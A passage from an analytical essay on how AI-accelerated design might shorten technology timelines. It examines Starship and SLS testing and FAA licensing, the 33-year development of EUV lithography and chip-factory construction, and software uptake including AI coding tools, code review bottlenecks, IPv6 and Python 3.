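| – | – | Full-scale flights until one reached orbit | 3.4 |
| Total | 11.2 | Total | 10.0 |

Besides analysis, the 8.3 years for SLS included repairs to a misaligned welding machine and the aftermath of a tornado that hit the factory.

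This comparison is unfair to SLS in some ways. NASA put a crew on the rocket's second flight, so it could not plan to lose a few rockets in testing. Congress also pushed NASA to keep the Space Shuttle's contractors. SLS can send a crew capsule to the Moon in one launch, whereas a Starship bound for the Moon must refuel in orbit. That may take six to 22 tanker flights, and nobody has yet shown that the refuelling works.

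In other ways the comparison favours SLS, which inherited its main engines and much of its booster design from the Shuttle. Starship needed new engines and aims for full reuse, which is more ambitious. Even with these inherited designs, the inspector general found in 2023 that the SLS engine and booster contracts had run about $6 billion over NASA's original projections and more than six years late. GAO had found in 2019 that NASA was understating the rocket's cost growth by moving some costs to later missions. *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026) reports that one adapter in those contracts was on track to cost nearly half a billion dollars. Careful analysis doesn't explain such costs, so the history of SLS is weak evidence that analysing first has to be slow.

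SpaceX has also missed many target dates. On 28 September 2019 Musk said he hoped to reach orbit within six months, but Starship first did so exactly seven years after that date. In late 2024 a SpaceX manager spoke of up to 25 flights in 2025, but Starship flew five times that year. The ship's payload bay can hold up to 60 of the company's new satellites, according to The Standard's *SpaceX spending on Starship tops 15 billion*, but its first two orbital flights carried 26 each.

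### From Flight 12 to Flight 13

On 22 May 2026, Flight 12 tested a new version of Starship. The ship reached its planned path despite losing an engine, but the booster hit the sea too fast.

| Date in 2026 | Days since Flight 12 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 5 | The FAA, which licenses commercial launches, ordered an investigation |
| 2 July | 41 | SpaceX published pictures of an engine test on the next ship |
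| 13 July | 52 | The FAA closed the investigation and approved the fixes |
| 16 July | 55 | SpaceX aborted the launch at the last second |
| 24 July | 63 | Flight 13 took off |

SpaceX led the investigation under FAA supervision, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). The ship lights its engines just before the two stages separate, and a change in the order in which those engines started left the booster pointing 90 degrees off its intended direction. Several booster engines then failed to relight. The most probable causes were heat damage to propulsion parts during ascent and badly set engine alarms.

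The redesign was fairly small. *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13* (Dinner, 2026) lists a new start-up sequence for the ship, hardware changes to the booster and alarm settings that match real flight conditions. SpaceX makes several rockets at once, so it didn't have to build one from scratch. In July 2023, four months before the second flight, it was already preparing the booster for the third (Bergin, 2023, *SpaceX focuses on launch site readiness ahead of Starship Flight 2*). After Flight 12, it could put the changes into the next vehicle and fire all the engines of both stages on the ground.

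Waiting for FAA approval probably delayed the launch by a few days at most, since the agency approved the fixes three days before the first launch attempt. Hardware caused the last delay. After the abort, crews rolled the booster back to its hangar to swap engines, according to Ars Technica's *Rocket Report* (2026).

The fixes worked on Flight 13, and the booster turned and flew back correctly. It then had a new problem, losing engines during its landing burn and hitting the water hard. Flight 14's booster came down under control in September. On Flight 15, in November, the booster ran short of fuel and had to land in the sea. The ship spent most of a day in orbit before the launch tower caught it, the first time the tower had caught a ship.

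### What a launch licence covers

An airliner's type certificate protects the people on board, while a launch licence protects everyone else. The FAA doesn't require an uncrewed rocket to work. It requires the expected number of casualties among the public to stay below one in 10,000 launches. Suppose a rocket has a one in ten chance of breaking up over a stretch of sea and islands where an average of one person lives per square kilometre, and its debris would endanger a combined area of 2,000 square metres, or 0.002 square kilometres. The expected casualties are

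0.1 × 0.002 × 1 = 0.0002

That is twice the limit. If a different route crosses an area with 0.3 people per square kilometre, the figure falls to 0.00006 and the rocket can fly, even though it is just as likely to explode. SpaceX moved Flight 12's path south over the Caribbean for this kind of reason.

After a failure, the FAA can let flights resume before the investigation ends if the public was not at risk. It did so for Flight 8, after SpaceX gave assurances that it had taken 11 corrective actions (Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes*).

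The 14 gaps between Starship's 15 flights ranged from 37 to 221 days, with a median of 74.

| Gap | Days | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| Flight 1 to 2 | 212 | 138 until SpaceX called the rocket ready, 71 waiting for a licence, 3 to launch |
| Flight 4 to 5 | 129 | About 60 until ready, about 68 waiting for a licence, 1 to launch |
| Flight 11 to 12 | 221 | New version and new launch pad, after a booster was wrecked in testing |
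| Flight 12 to 13 | 63 | 52 until the FAA approved the fixes, with engine tests in the meantime, then 11 to launch |

The first flight had wrecked the launch pad, and crews rebuilt it with concrete and a water-cooled steel plate. The FAA's investigation ended on 8 September 2023 with 63 corrective actions, but closing it did not allow launches to resume (FAA, 2023). Wildlife officials still had to review the new water system. Before Flight 5, the FAA needed more time because SpaceX had changed the flight plan and the area that its sonic booms would affect.

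These two waits total 139 days, about 11% of the 1,303 days between Flights 1 and 15. The figure depends on SpaceX's own dates for when it was ready, and the company kept working on the rockets while it waited, so the true delay may be smaller. Other gaps may include shorter waits that the public record doesn't show. Even so, engineering and manufacture clearly took most of the time.

A short gap between flights isn't always efficient. Flight 7 broke up in January 2025 after leaks and fires. SpaceX's director of Starship engineering, Shana Diez, thought a design change was the most likely cause (Wccftech's *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7’s Surprising Mid-Air Explosion*). Engineers fired the next ship's engines for 60 seconds, with three arrangements of the fuel lines, to reproduce the vibration from Flight 7. They then changed the lines, the fuel temperature and the thrust,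 and added vents and a nitrogen system to prevent fires (SatNews, 2025). Flight 8 took off only 49 days after Flight 7 and exploded at a similar point, and SpaceX also lost the ship on Flight 9.

Scientific American's *Can SpaceX Solve Its ‘Exploding Starships’ Problem?* argued that all three flights had essentially the same kind of mishap. SpaceX disagreed and blamed an engine hardware failure for the loss of Flight 8, according to *SpaceX reveals why its Starship Flight 8 Ship exploded*. No ship splashed down under control for nine months, from November 2024 to August 2025, so a few more weeks of analysis after Flight 7 might have been worth the delay.

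### What faster design would change

Better analysis helps most where flights are far apart and expensive. In the eight-fault example, suppose an AI cuts the time needed to find half of the remaining faults from a year to three months. With ten weeks between flights, the time to success falls from 1.6 years to 0.9. The best plan now includes six months of analysis, and two rockets are lost instead of eight. With three years between flights, the time to success falls from 5.5 years to 1.9.

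The two faults that only a flight can reveal raise the totals with AI to 1.3 years and 7.9 years, and most of the 7.9 years is spent waiting for the next rocket. A science-only AI could reduce the number of such faults by choosing better ground tests or putting sensors in better places. It would still need flight data, for example on how very cold fuel behaves when one Starship refuels another in orbit.

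After Flight 12, an instant diagnosis would have saved at most the 41 days before the pictures of the engine test, and probably much less, because crews also needed that time to prepare the ship. It would not have shortened the 11 days after the FAA's approval. AI might have saved more time by preventing failures. If it had spotted the danger in the design change before Flight 7, SpaceX could have avoided losing at least one ship and perhaps shortened the nine-month gap.

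### Where a failure costs too much

Repeated testing is harder to justify when failures affect other people. After Flight 7 exploded, the FAA slowed and diverted aircraft around the falling debris. *FAA Starship Flight 7 Mishap Investigation Closed* (Patton, 2025) mentions one confirmed case of minor damage to a vehicle in the Turks and Caicos Islands. Flight 12's booster failure put five aircraft into holding patterns and delayed six departures (*FAA grounds SpaceX Starship after V3 debut*, Astronomy). Nobody was hurt, but a company that tests more often because design has become cheap will cause more of these disruptions.

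Some payloads are also too valuable to risk. Fortune (2016) reported that when a Falcon 9 exploded on the ground during a test firing in September 2016, it destroyed Amos-6, a satellite Facebook had leased. SpaceX could build another rocket quickly, but replacing the satellite would take the customer much longer. The company risked less on the first flight of its larger Falcon Heavy in 2018, which carried a Tesla car. NASA later chose that rocket to launch its one-of-a-kind Roman space telescope.

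Engineers have to know how risky a rocket is before it carries a crew. NASA required the spacecraft that take its astronauts to the space station to have at most a 1 in 270 chance of killing them. Showing this with 95% confidence from flights alone would take about 810 flights without a fatal failure. SLS has flown twice, so nearly all the confidence in it has to come from analysis and ground tests. Falcon 9 had flown about 620 times by March 2026, mostly without people, and had succeeded more than 99% of the time. Starship would need almost 200 years to make 810 flights at its average rate so far, but just over two years at one flight a day.

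## Extreme-ultraviolet lithography and chip factories

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on today's chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A Japanese researcher presented the first images made this way in 1986, and the first phones with EUV-printed chips went on sale in 2019. No regulator had to approve the method, so those 33 years went almost entirely on engineering, raising money and convincing customers. Building a factory for such chips takes another two to five years.

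### How light prints a circuit

Lithography resembles developing a photograph. A machine shines light onto a *mask*, which carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and projects a smaller image of the pattern onto a silicon disc called a *wafer*. The wafer is coated with *photoresist*, a chemical that changes where the light hits it. Other machines develop the coating, then etch the pattern into the layer beneath or add new material. The factory repeats this dozens of times, building each layer on top of the last.

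The smallest detail a machine can print is roughly

k × λ/NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA is the *numerical aperture*, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the rest of the process. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so if k is 0.32 they print details of about 46 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so with the same k, a machine with an NA of only 0.33 prints details of about 13 nanometres.

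Chipmakers can get finer details from deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography by splitting one layer into several exposures, but this is slow. ASML, the Dutch company that makes every extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine on the market, estimates that a "7-nanometre" generation chip needs nine lithography steps with EUV or 34 with DUV (VerWey, 2024, *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*).

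Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror consists of many thin layers of molybdenum and silicon and reflects less than 70% of the light. After ten mirrors that each reflect 67%, about 2% of the light is left (0.67¹⁰). Raising each mirror's reflectivity only slightly, to 70%, would deliver over 50% more light to the wafer.

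With such losses, the light source has to be very powerful. ASML's source drops 50,000 beads of molten tin a second, each about 30 micrometres across, and hits every bead twice with a laser. The first pulse spreads the bead out, and the second turns it into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma gives off EUV light. Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues explain in *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* that delivering 200 watts of EUV light to the rest of the machine takes more than 20 kilowatts of laser power.

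### Where the 33 years went

The basic physics took only a few years. Hiroo Kinoshita, at the Japanese telephone company NTT, had found no way to focus extreme-ultraviolet light until a paper by Jim Underwood and Troy Barbee reported multilayer mirrors (SPIE, *Hiroo Kinoshita*). Kinoshita's 1986 images had details of 4 micrometres. By 1990 researchers at AT&T had reached 50 nanometres (Naulleau 2019, *EUV Lithography*), which was finer than any factory would need for more than a decade.

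Convincing other people was harder. When Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the US government in 1986, reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need details as small as 0.1 micrometres. Intel put $200 million into EUV in 1992, but the government stopped funding its national laboratories' EUV programme a few years later. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC, which committed $250 million to keep the laboratories' work going. That year an industry task force still ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV.

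ASML joined the consortium in 1999. The consortium hoped to have a machine on a factory floor by 2004, but ASML didn't ship its first two prototypes until 2006, and they went to research centres in Belgium and New York State. A pre-production machine reached Samsung in 2010. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's programme in 1997, had predicted that volume production would start in 2006 and later admitted he was off by 13 years (Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*).

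The table sorts the years by their main obstacle. The kinds of work overlapped, so the boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| Period | Years | Main obstacle | What nobody knew | What thought alone might have settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | 4 | Physics | Whether layered mirrors could form sharp images | That chips would need such fine details |
| 1990–1997 | 7 | Money and backers | Whether EUV would beat its rivals | Some of the rivals' limits |
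| 1997–2006 | 9 | Components and suppliers | Whether anyone could make good enough mirrors and masks and run them together in a vacuum | The required precision, but not how to achieve it |
| 2006–2017 | 11 | Engineering of the light source | How to get enough light without ruining the nearest mirror | Part of the improvement in efficiency |
| 2017–2019 | 2 | Customers' own development | How machine, mask and photoresist would behave in mass production | Very little |

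The reviewers could have avoided their mistake in 1986. Chipmakers were then printing details of about 1 micrometre and halving that size every five or six years, so they would reach 0.1 micrometres in less than 20 years. Calculation could also have saved effort on some rival methods. Nikon worked until 2005 on printing with beams of electrons. Electrons repel one another, so a beam strong enough to expose a wafer quickly blurs the image. A science-only AI might have shown much earlier that this method would never be fast enough.

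Better analysis wouldn't have prevented all the funding delays, though. Chipmakers kept finding ways to print finer details with DUV, which made EUV less urgent in the early 2000s. Chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001, and research budgets suffered. The US government also kept EUV LLC from licensing its technology to Japanese toolmakers, and the consortium's former head blamed this restriction for the lack of competition.

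### From 10 watts to 250

The light source held EUV back the longest. The table compares its power with what factories needed. The figures for 2011 and 2013–2016 come from Fomenkov and colleagues, who count only power that stayed steady for an hour. The 2007 figure comes from Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography revisited*, and the 2017 figure comes from the ERC Association's *EUV ERC Industry Partner Achieves Milestone in EUV Lithography*. *Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) supplies the rest of the power data. The 100-watt requirement comes from EEJournal (2012).

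| Year | Power achieved, watts | Power needed, watts |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 30, but unstable | 115 for 100 wafers an hour |
| 2011 | 10 at customers' sites | 100 for 60 wafers an hour |
| 2012 | 20 at customers' sites | 100 for 60 wafers an hour |
| 2013 | 50 in development | 250 for 125 wafers an hour |
| 2014–2015 | 40, then 80, then 100 | 250 for 125 wafers an hour |
| 2015–2016 | 210 in ASML's own laboratory | 250 for 125 wafers an hour |
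| 2017 | 250 | 250 for 125 wafers an hour |

The power target also rose, partly because finer patterns needed more light. Engineers in the mid-2000s thought 115 watts would be enough for 100 wafers an hour, but by 2017 Fomenkov and colleagues put the figure above 200 watts.

The EUV source's output power doubled about every 16 months between 2011 and 2017, and more powerful lasers account for less than half of the gain. From 2011 to 2016, the laser power hitting the tin rose about 2.5-fold, from about 8 kilowatts to over 20, while the share converted into EUV light rose about sixfold, from 0.8% to about 5%.

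Much of the extra efficiency came from the first laser pulse, which spreads out the bead of tin before the main pulse arrives. The bead is much narrower than the main beam, so most of the beam would otherwise miss it. Engineers could work that out on paper, but the best shape and density for the tin were harder to predict, and they compared targets by firing at them and measuring the light. An AI with a good plasma model could have narrowed the search.

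AI would have had more trouble with the mirror that collects the light, because tin debris gradually coats it. Engineers fill the chamber with low-pressure hydrogen, which slows the debris and combines with tin to form a gas that pumps can remove. But some of that gas breaks down on the chamber walls and leaves the tin behind. The industry wanted critical parts to last 30,000 hours, or 3.4 years of continuous running. By 2017 a mirror had survived 100 billion pulses, about 23 days of continuous firing. Accelerated tests can shorten such a trial, but engineers still have to run the machine long enough to find out what wears it down.

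ASML was also short of money. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, agreed to put about $6 billion into the company in return for shares and more EUV research. In 2013 ASML bought Cymer, the Californian firm that developed the EUV light source. Customers began to invest heavily in EUV factories only in 2018, after the source reached 250 watts.

### Does it help to know that the answer exists?

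*High-NA* machines, the next generation of EUV, show how long development takes when the basic method already works. They use the same wavelength but raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which reduces the smallest detail they can print from 13 nanometres to 8. The depth over which the image stays sharp is inversely proportional to the square of the numerical aperture, so it shrinks to about 36% of its previous value. Chipmakers therefore need thinner photoresist and flatter wafers. They also need new masks and measurement methods, according to the Belgian research centre imec.

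In November 2016 ASML agreed to buy a quarter of the Zeiss business that makes its mirrors, largely to pay for high-NA optics. It shipped the first high-NA machine to Intel seven years later, in December 2023. In 2022 ASML expected customers to use the machines in volume production in 2025, and it later revised this to 2025–2026. Intel finished acceptance tests on the first production model in December 2025 and plans to use high-NA in its 14A process. TSMC said in 2025 that its A14 process, due in 2028, wouldn't need high-NA. As in the early 2000s, chipmakers need the new machines less urgently because they have a cheaper way to use existing ones.

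Export controls have kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China, which is trying to build its own. In early 2025 a laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype that former ASML engineers had helped to reverse-engineer, according to StratNews Global's *China's ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on a Reuters investigation. The prototype produced EUV light but had made no working chips. The government wants it to make them by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic (TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*). It still hadn't made any by August 2026 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*).

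| Step | ASML and its partners | China |
|---|---|---|
| Organised programme to first prototype | 1997–2006, 9 years | About 2019–2025, 6 years |
| Prototype to first test chips | 2006–2008, 2 years | 2025 to 2028 or 2030, 3–5 years if the targets hold |
| Test chips to volume production | 2008–2019, 11 years | Perhaps until the late 2030s |

China skipped the decade in which Western and Japanese researchers argued about whether EUV would work. It seems to have saved little time after that. The Chinese prototype took six years, which is three years less than ASML's if ASML's work is counted from 1997, but a year more if it is counted from 2001, when ASML assigned a team to build one. The six years refer to China's wider drive for self-sufficiency in chips, so the EUV work may have taken less time.

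The date in the last row comes from *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). The paper uses ASML's history to estimate how long China will take, so its forecast isn't independent evidence of how much time knowing the answer saves. If the forecast is right, China will need 18 to 20 years from 2019, compared with 33 for the original inventors.

In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented a separate 15-watt light source and said it would be ready for commercial use in three to five years. The company says that 90% of the source's parts are Chinese (Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). At ASML's pace after 2011, going from 15 watts to 250 would take about five years. Experts interviewed by Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China could build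 a viable machine within a decade and thought such announcements were partly meant to attract funding and weaken export controls.

ASML's chief executive said in November 2026 that China's advanced chip technology was 10 to 15 years behind (凤凰网's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026), in Chinese), and the head of Zeiss put the gap in EUV at about 15 years (Rahmoune (2026), in *Machine EUV*, in French). Both companies have an interest in the matter because they would lose business to a Chinese rival, but the ASML executive's explanation is plausible. A competitor has to match the optics, the light source and the precise controls, and then keep the machine running for years. ASML makes only about 15% of an EUV machine and buys the rest from about 5,000 suppliers, many of which won't or can't sell to China.

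China's progress with older machines supports the cautious view. It began producing its own immersion DUV machines, which focus light through a layer of water, only in July 2026 (Li 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It aims to make five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A science-only AI could supply some of the know-how that Chinese engineers lack, such as a recipe for polishing the mirrors. But a company would still need the right machines and practice to follow the recipe.

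### From an empty site to working chips

Once the machines exist, a chipmaker needs a factory to use them in. It chooses a site with enough water and electricity, and obtains permits for construction, air pollution and waste water. Contractors build a clean room with very little dust or vibration. Then the machines arrive. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and fills 40 shipping containers. Engineers connect hundreds of machines to power, gas and vacuum lines and adjust each one. In *process qualification*, they run trial wafers until the chips meet their specifications and pass reliability tests. Finally, they increase output while reducing the number of faulty chips.

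VerWey's earlier study *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021) compared how long chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took from the start of construction to production. The average was 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. The gap widened over time, and in the 2010s American factories averaged 918 days and Taiwanese ones 642. These averages mix large and small factories, so they don't show how long the same project would take in each place.

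Two TSMC factories come closer to providing that comparison. The company started building one in Tainan, Taiwan, in 2018. In May 2020 it announced its first advanced factory in Arizona, for the same family of chips.

| | Tainan, first phase | Arizona, first factory |
|---|---|---|
| Construction began | January 2018 | April 2021 |
| First machines moved in | Early 2019 | December 2022 |
| Volume production | Second quarter of 2020 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
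| Construction before machines, years | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Installation, qualification and first ramp, years | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Total, years | 2.3 | 3.6 |

The Arizona factory took over 50% longer, even though TSMC had already worked out the process in Taiwan. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 and blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing the machines. Local building unions blamed the company's management instead. Production began in 2024, the year TSMC had originally announced.

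Permits also caused some of the delay. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2025 that every step needed a permit and that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. He said TSMC had spent $35 million helping to establish about 18,000 rules, because the local authorities had none for such a factory. A science-only AI could have drafted those rules quickly, but officials would still have had to agree to them. It could have helped even less with the shortage of pipefitters.

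American rules can't explain all of the delay, since building in a new location is slow in other countries too. TSMC's first factory in Japan makes older, simpler chips, and crews worked on it around the clock, but it still took about 2.7 years from the start of construction to production, longer than the advanced factory in Tainan.

### Why yield takes months to learn

*Yield* is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and they fall at random, a chip with an area of A square centimetres has a yield of about

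e^(−A × D)

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of chips measuring 1 square centimetre work, but only 55% of those measuring 6 square centimetres do. A factory may therefore make good phone chips long before it can make large AI chips at a reasonable cost.

Engineers raise the yield by finding the cause of the defects, changing the process and checking the next wafers. An advanced wafer takes about three months to go through the line. Suppose a new factory's first wafers have 0.8 defects per square centimetre, and each round of changes halves that density.

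| Months after the first wafers start | Defects per square centimetre | Yield of small chips | Yield of large chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 45% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.4 | 67% | 9% |
| 9 | 0.2 | 82% | 30% |
| 12 | 0.1 | 90% | 55% |

If an AI helped engineers remove three-quarters of the defects each time, they would get below the defect level in the last row after nine months instead of twelve. Even a perfect diagnosis of the first wafers would take six months to confirm, because the corrected wafers also need three months in the line. Starting more wafers each week gives engineers more data but doesn't bring the first result sooner.

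Real factories learn faster than this example suggests. Engineers inspect wafers partway through, run short tests of only a few production steps, and process urgent wafers first. Many factories also use AI in process control. But some faults, such as a weak connection between two layers, may show up only when someone switches on the finished chip.

EUV itself speeds up learning because it reduces the number of lithography steps. If each step and the work that follows it take about a day, replacing 34 steps with nine shortens each round of learning by about 25 days.

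A company can also copy what it has learned to another site. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the yield in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than in comparable factories in Taiwan. TSMC therefore seems to have lost little time relearning the process in Arizona, and most of the extra delay probably came from construction and installation.

### Years and shares by stage

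In the table, design includes the work up to ASML's first full prototypes, although much of that work was making and measuring real mirrors. The Arizona factory's timeline starts at its announcement.

| Stage | EUV lithography, years | Share | Arizona factory, years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 20 | 61% | 0.9, including early permits | 20% |
| Physical testing | 11 | 33% | Part of scale-up | – |
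| Approval | None | – | Alongside design and construction | – |
| Scale-up | 2 | 6% | 3.6 | 80% |
| Total to volume production | 33 | 100% | 4.5 | 100% |

Uptake of EUV after 2019 depended partly on how many machines ASML could make. In 2022 ASML was trying to raise output from 40 a year to about 60, and Hofman reports that the main difficulty was getting suppliers to expand. It delivered 44 in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 凤凰网. Weaker demand may explain part of the delay in reaching 60, but chipmakers that want more machines now have to wait for ASML's suppliers to build more capacity.

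## New software versions and internet protocols

Software needs no factory, and its makers can send a finished program to a million people in an afternoon, usually without asking a regulator. Uptake can still take decades. In 2026, about half of Google's users still reached its services through IPv4, the internet's old addressing system, 28 years after engineers had settled on its replacement, IPv6. AI has also changed programming early and deeply, so researchers can already measure how much sooner software reaches users when the design stage gets faster.

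### More code than releases

A programmer saves a small set of changes as a *commit*, then bundles commits into a *pull request* so that colleagues can review the changes and add them to the shared program. From time to time the team publishes a numbered version, called a *release*.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each step. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents, which work alone and return a pull request.

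| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the release figure leaves out autonomous agents. But with interactive agents alone, commits still rose by 109% and releases by only 20%.

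Demirer and colleagues explain this with a formula. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one step by A, while people put as much effort into the next step as before. The output of the next step then grows by a factor of

[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ measures how strongly the next step depends on the previous step's output, and the exponents reflect an estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises the next step's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Amdahl's law would allow output to double, because programmers could move the time they saved to the slower step. This formula instead holds their effort on that step fixed.

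The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

Developers chose when to adopt AI, and people often take up a new tool just as they start a busy project, which could make AI's effect look larger than it is. To check for this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two other tools. A paid GitHub subscription without AI had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%. AI's effect is much larger than either. The figures for releases are less certain because they cover public projects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, so they miss most company software and any product that takes a year to finish.

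### Where the extra code waited

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set engineers a target in June 2025 of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months. By this measure, a developer's own use of AI raised output by about 46%. The rest of the increase occurred for everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers can't tell from the data how much of it came from AI. AI therefore multiplied output by somewhere between about 1.5 and 2.1.

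The extra code waited for human reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merging. That cutoff peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Careful human review got no faster, and the company kept up by sending fewer changes through it.

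Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so quality didn't drop suddenly, though this measure misses faults that take months to appear. The company was also an unusually favourable setting for AI, with no limit on spending and plenty of new code. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects, where many migrations have to take place, the gain was only 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

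Companies disagree about whether to keep human code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other companies want people to remain accountable for every change. Dropping human review would remove the wait for reviewers, but users would depend on automated checks to catch faults.

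### IPv6 and the cost of moving first

Every device on the internet needs an address. The old system, IPv4, uses 32-bit addresses, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. Its replacement, IPv6, uses 128-bit addresses, which will not run out. Engineers published the first IPv6 specification in 1995 and a revised one in 1998.

IPv4 messages have no room for IPv6's longer addresses, so an IPv4 device can't contact an IPv6 device directly. Engineers looked for a protocol to connect the two but found none workable, according to *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region.

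A shop that adds IPv6 to its website still has to run IPv4, or it loses every customer who doesn't have IPv6. It pays for both and saves money only when it can switch IPv4 off, which depends on almost everyone else, so everyone has a reason to wait. A product has a *network effect* when its benefit depends on how many others use it, and here that effect slows the adoption of IPv6.

Engineers also made IPv4 last longer with *network address translation*, which lets a whole household, or thousands of mobile customers, share one address. Internet providers that had invested heavily in IPv4 equipment could keep using it, while newer companies, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, had more reason to build on IPv6 from the start. Technical improvements can therefore slow a migration by making the old technology easier to keep using.

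How far IPv6 has spread depends on what one counts.

| Measurement in 2026 | IPv6 share |
|---|---|
| Google's users, late March | 50% |
| World's internet users, APNIC's estimate, April | 42% |
| Web requests to Cloudflare, third quarter | 30% |
| Traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, April | About 10% |

Google's figure first reached 50% on 28 March, according to Tom's Hardware. APNIC reports a lower figure because it weights each country by its number of internet users. The figure for Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of websites, comes from TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* and includes bot traffic. That figure was slightly higher a year earlier, perhaps because automated traffic has grown since. The network engineer Randy Bush supplied the Seattle figure and argued that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube (Bush, 2026, *More than half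 of google traffic is now ipv6*).

A reader of APNIC's article calculated that IPv6 has gained about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace, Google's figure would reach 90% in about 2038, and some networks would still need IPv4 after that.

### Python 3 and its libraries

Python is a popular programming language. Its developers released Python 3 in December 2008 to correct old design mistakes, knowing that many existing programs would not run on it. Dividing the whole number 7 by 2, for example, gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3.

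Some of the changes stop an old program immediately, which makes them easy to find. The change to how division works can be more dangerous, because a payroll program may keep running but calculate the wrong pay. A company therefore has to retest the whole program, including parts nobody has changed for years.

Most programs also rely on *libraries*, collections of code that other people maintain. A program can't normally combine a library that works only in Python 2 with one that works only in Python 3, so it can't move to Python 3 until all its libraries work in it. If a program uses 20 libraries and each has a 90% chance of being ready, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are ready is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 82%.

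Libraries also depend on one another. NumPy, which handles large tables of numbers, first supported Python 3 in August 2010. SciPy, which builds on NumPy, followed in February 2011, and the charting library Matplotlib in November 2012. A scientist who needed all three had to wait almost four years after Python 3's release to switch. Volunteers maintained many such libraries and had little reason to hurry while most of their users were still on Python 2.

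Python's developers had hoped that an automatic converter would do much of the work of moving code from Python 2 to Python 3, but many library authors preferred to write code that ran on both. Python 3.3 made this easier in 2012 by restoring the u prefix that Python 2 used to mark text strings. If Python 3 had been designed to make such shared code easy when it was released in 2008, the transition might have been several years shorter.

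Python's developers planned to end support for Python 2 in 2015 but postponed this to 1 January 2020. In the annual survey by the Python Software Foundation and the software company JetBrains, the share of respondents who mainly used Python 3 rose from 75% in 2017 to 84% in 2018 and 90% in 2019. The survey probably misses many old programs that banks and laboratories still run but nobody actively develops. AI tools that convert code could have shortened the editing, but each team would still have had to wait for its libraries to support Python 3 and check the converted code.

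### How TLS 1.3 spread faster

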